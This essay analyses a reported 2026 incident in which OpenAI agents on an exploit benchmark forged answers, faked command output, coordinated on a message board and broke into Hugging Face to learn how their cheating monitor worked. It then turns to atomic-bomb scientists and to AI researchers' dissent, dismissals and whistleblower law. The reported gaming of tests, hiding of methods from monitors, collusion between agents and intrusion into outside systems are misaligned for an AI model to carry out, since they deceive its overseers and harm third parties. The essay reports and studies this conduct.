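The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave outsiders an unusual chance to examine a company's records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and what they could not examine.

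| Subject | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | About 1.2 million entries from the main message board | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, probably a small minority |
| Agents' written reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts | Small parts of most transcripts |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents | The internal model that accounted for about 95% |
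| OpenAI's staff and systems | Conversations with nine researchers | Direct access to the systems |
| Period | Mainly 7 to 13 July | Message boards that agents had used in training since May, and attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | Whether safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, which asks each one to break into a program through a specified flaw. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed they could leave messages for one another in a store of software packages. About 1,200 joined the main message board. They soon worked out how to forge the answers, but their written reasoning showed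 they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how that scorer worked.

The investigators found that many agents already had a way to produce the answers and were trying to hide how they had got them. This was an important correction to OpenAI's first report, which said, according to The Decoder, that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. If theft had been the main reason, guarding the solutions better would have removed much of the incentive to break in, but it wouldn't have stopped agents from trying to hide how they got their answers.

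The investigators' own account also improved as they saw more. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but the investigators returned twice. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, it shared an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would have been worse, and readers would have been unable to tell.

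Some errors may remain in the findings because the investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. They could not rule out that it had lied. Some agents had also learned to fake the recorded output of their commands, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes that the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, but more convincing ones would be hard to detect.

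OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One removal they disclosed concerned how the internal model was trained and used. Other companies would need that information to avoid training a similar model, but it is also the information OpenAI had the most commercial reason to keep secret.

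Oppenheimer could make the army explain how Oak Ridge worked because the army needed Los Alamos to vouch for the plant's safety. OpenAI didn't need METR's approval to keep training models, so the investigators could only ask for information. METR called on AI companies to log such incidents, and ideally to let independent researchers investigate the worst, soon after OpenAI first reported the attack and before the investigation began, The Decoder reports. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators since November, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi, which should give them more time for reading than the investigators had.

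### Bohr, Franck, Szilard and Rotblat

The other cost concerns what happens when scientists have no doubts about their results but disagree with the people who use them.

In 1944 Niels Bohr wanted the Allies to tell Stalin about the bomb before it was built, hoping to prevent an arms race. Winston Churchill angrily rejected the idea in May. President Roosevelt was encouraging in August, but in September he and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr investigated in case he was leaking information to the Russians.

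James Franck, an émigré physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired a committee that reported in June 1945. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that international control required. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Within days, a panel of four scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that no demonstration was likely to end the war. They also said scientists had no special competence in political or military questions.

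Szilard then organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, published terms of surrender. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version in July. Szilard sent it through official channels. It passed through Groves's office and reached the War Department on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad, and he probably never saw it.

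Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviets, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Hardly any other scientist left the project for reasons of conscience.

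Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue from such cases in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* that only the person who makes a decision can reliably affect it, and that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders aren't enough. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, accepts the weaker claim that people have to understand an institution to influence it, but isn't fully convinced of the stronger one. A reader named Ramiro replied that Bohr and Szilard had attempted something very difficult, and that officials had no reason to treat experts on building the bomb as authorities on its use. He also pointed to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a case where governments did act on a scientific warning, though he thought the warning happened to agree with their interests.

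Burja and Lerangis's conclusion is too strong even for the physicists. Szilard helped persuade Roosevelt to take an interest in uranium in 1939, when he held no office. In 1945 the scientists disagreed with each other. The government heard from four eminent scientists who favoured using the bomb, so it did not simply overrule its scientists. In a poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory that July, 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. Most of the rest preferred some kind of demonstration, but they disagreed over whether it should be a military demonstration in Japan.

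Secrecy limited whom the dissenters could address. Franck and Szilard could write to officials but not to newspapers or to most members of Congress, who didn't know the project existed. Rotblat could resign but couldn't publicly explain why. We can't know whether a public debate would have changed Truman's decision in the middle of a war, but it would have given the scientists more than one chance to make their case.

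### What the scientists won in 1946

After Hiroshima, the Chicago scientists could speak in public, and they had more influence. In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen describes how they founded associations and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave lectures, and joined colleagues from other sites to lobby Congress. They helped defeat the War Department's bill and win a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Hansen presents this as a model for AI developers, and it is the best historical counterexample to the claim that scientists lose all influence once an institution owns their work.

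The victory was only partial, because the same scientists also wanted to free research from official secrecy, and the Act they supported created Restricted Data. Civilian control also did not guarantee that officials would listen to scientists. In 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled them a few months later. In 1954, partly because of that advice, the AEC used its authority over secrets to withdraw Oppenheimer's security clearance, which excluded him from later discussions.

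### Researchers whom a rival would hire

Rotblat had no rival bomb project that he would have considered joining. An AI researcher who quarrels with OpenAI can go to Anthropic, Google or Meta, all of which compete for a small number of specialists. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) includes a report by their Axios colleague Maria Curi that a small group of elite researchers is challenging executives and shaping company policy. Curi argues that any deal the companies make with the government or each other will have to satisfy these scientists. According to a Russian summary of her article by 72news.ru, they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers in several states. A source close to the administration complained that the researchers had emasculated the company.

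This influence depends on how hard the researchers are to replace. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems do more of the work of building new models. Only the most sought-after researchers have that power now, and a junior engineer who objects to a policy is easier to replace.

The largest collective effort so far was the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, which asked the US government to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatories including herself and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of all frontier laboratory employees. That is a large minority for people criticising the pace of their own industry.

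Resignations drew more attention. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that, within a week of each other in February, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a letter saying that the world was in peril. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, alarmed by findings about the Hugging Face attack that METR and Redwood had published a few days earlier. His warning spread widely, and soon afterwards the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing frontier research. Coxon's case is almost the reverse of Rotblat's, because outsiders had published the evidence that troubled him and he could say publicly why he was leaving.

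But the signatories had addressed the government, and both the Trump administration and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta oppose a slowdown, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. The staff have had more success with their employers, who need them, than with officials. It is also hard to say how far the employees persuaded Amodei and Altman, since both had spoken about the dangers of AI for years and had just had a summer of embarrassing incidents.

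### The secret as grounds for dismissal

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the people who had examined the Hugging Face attack. The investigators looked at the researchers' phones and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

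All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. Korbak, whom OpenAI had assigned to work with the outside investigators, said disappearing messages were normal security practice. Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove her access to it. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem.

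OpenAI said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It declined to give details. The researchers told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, that they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts, because showing what the researchers disclosed might mean disclosing it again. OpenAI may be right, but employees have learned very little from the case about what is safe to say. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three said in their open letter that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues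 from speaking up.

The three researchers' main technical concern was that new designs would do more of the reasoning internally, where nobody could read it. The agents' written reasoning had let METR and Redwood work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A model's design is also among a company's most valuable secrets. Even Anthropic, which has promised METR's staff nearly the same access as its own, tells employees not to share model architectures with METR. A researcher who thinks a design is unsafe therefore can't explain why to an outside expert without risking dismissal.

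Ordinary American whistleblower law gives AI researchers limited help because it mainly protects employees who report illegal acts, and the dangers that worry these researchers are often legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after internal channels had failed. About half of them signed the request anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

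California's law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, even if nobody has broken the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final version covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and it protects reports to the authorities or to people inside the company with power to act. Balesni and Korbak might have qualified, but the law would not protect a conversation with an outside research group.

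A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover all current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes it as still pending in November.

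That month, Axios published warnings from more than two dozen sources about unreleased models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Some described internal models that had hidden how they reached their answers or invented explanations to satisfy human monitors. Representative Casar said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. Because the sources were anonymous and the models are unreleased, nobody outside the companies can test their claims.
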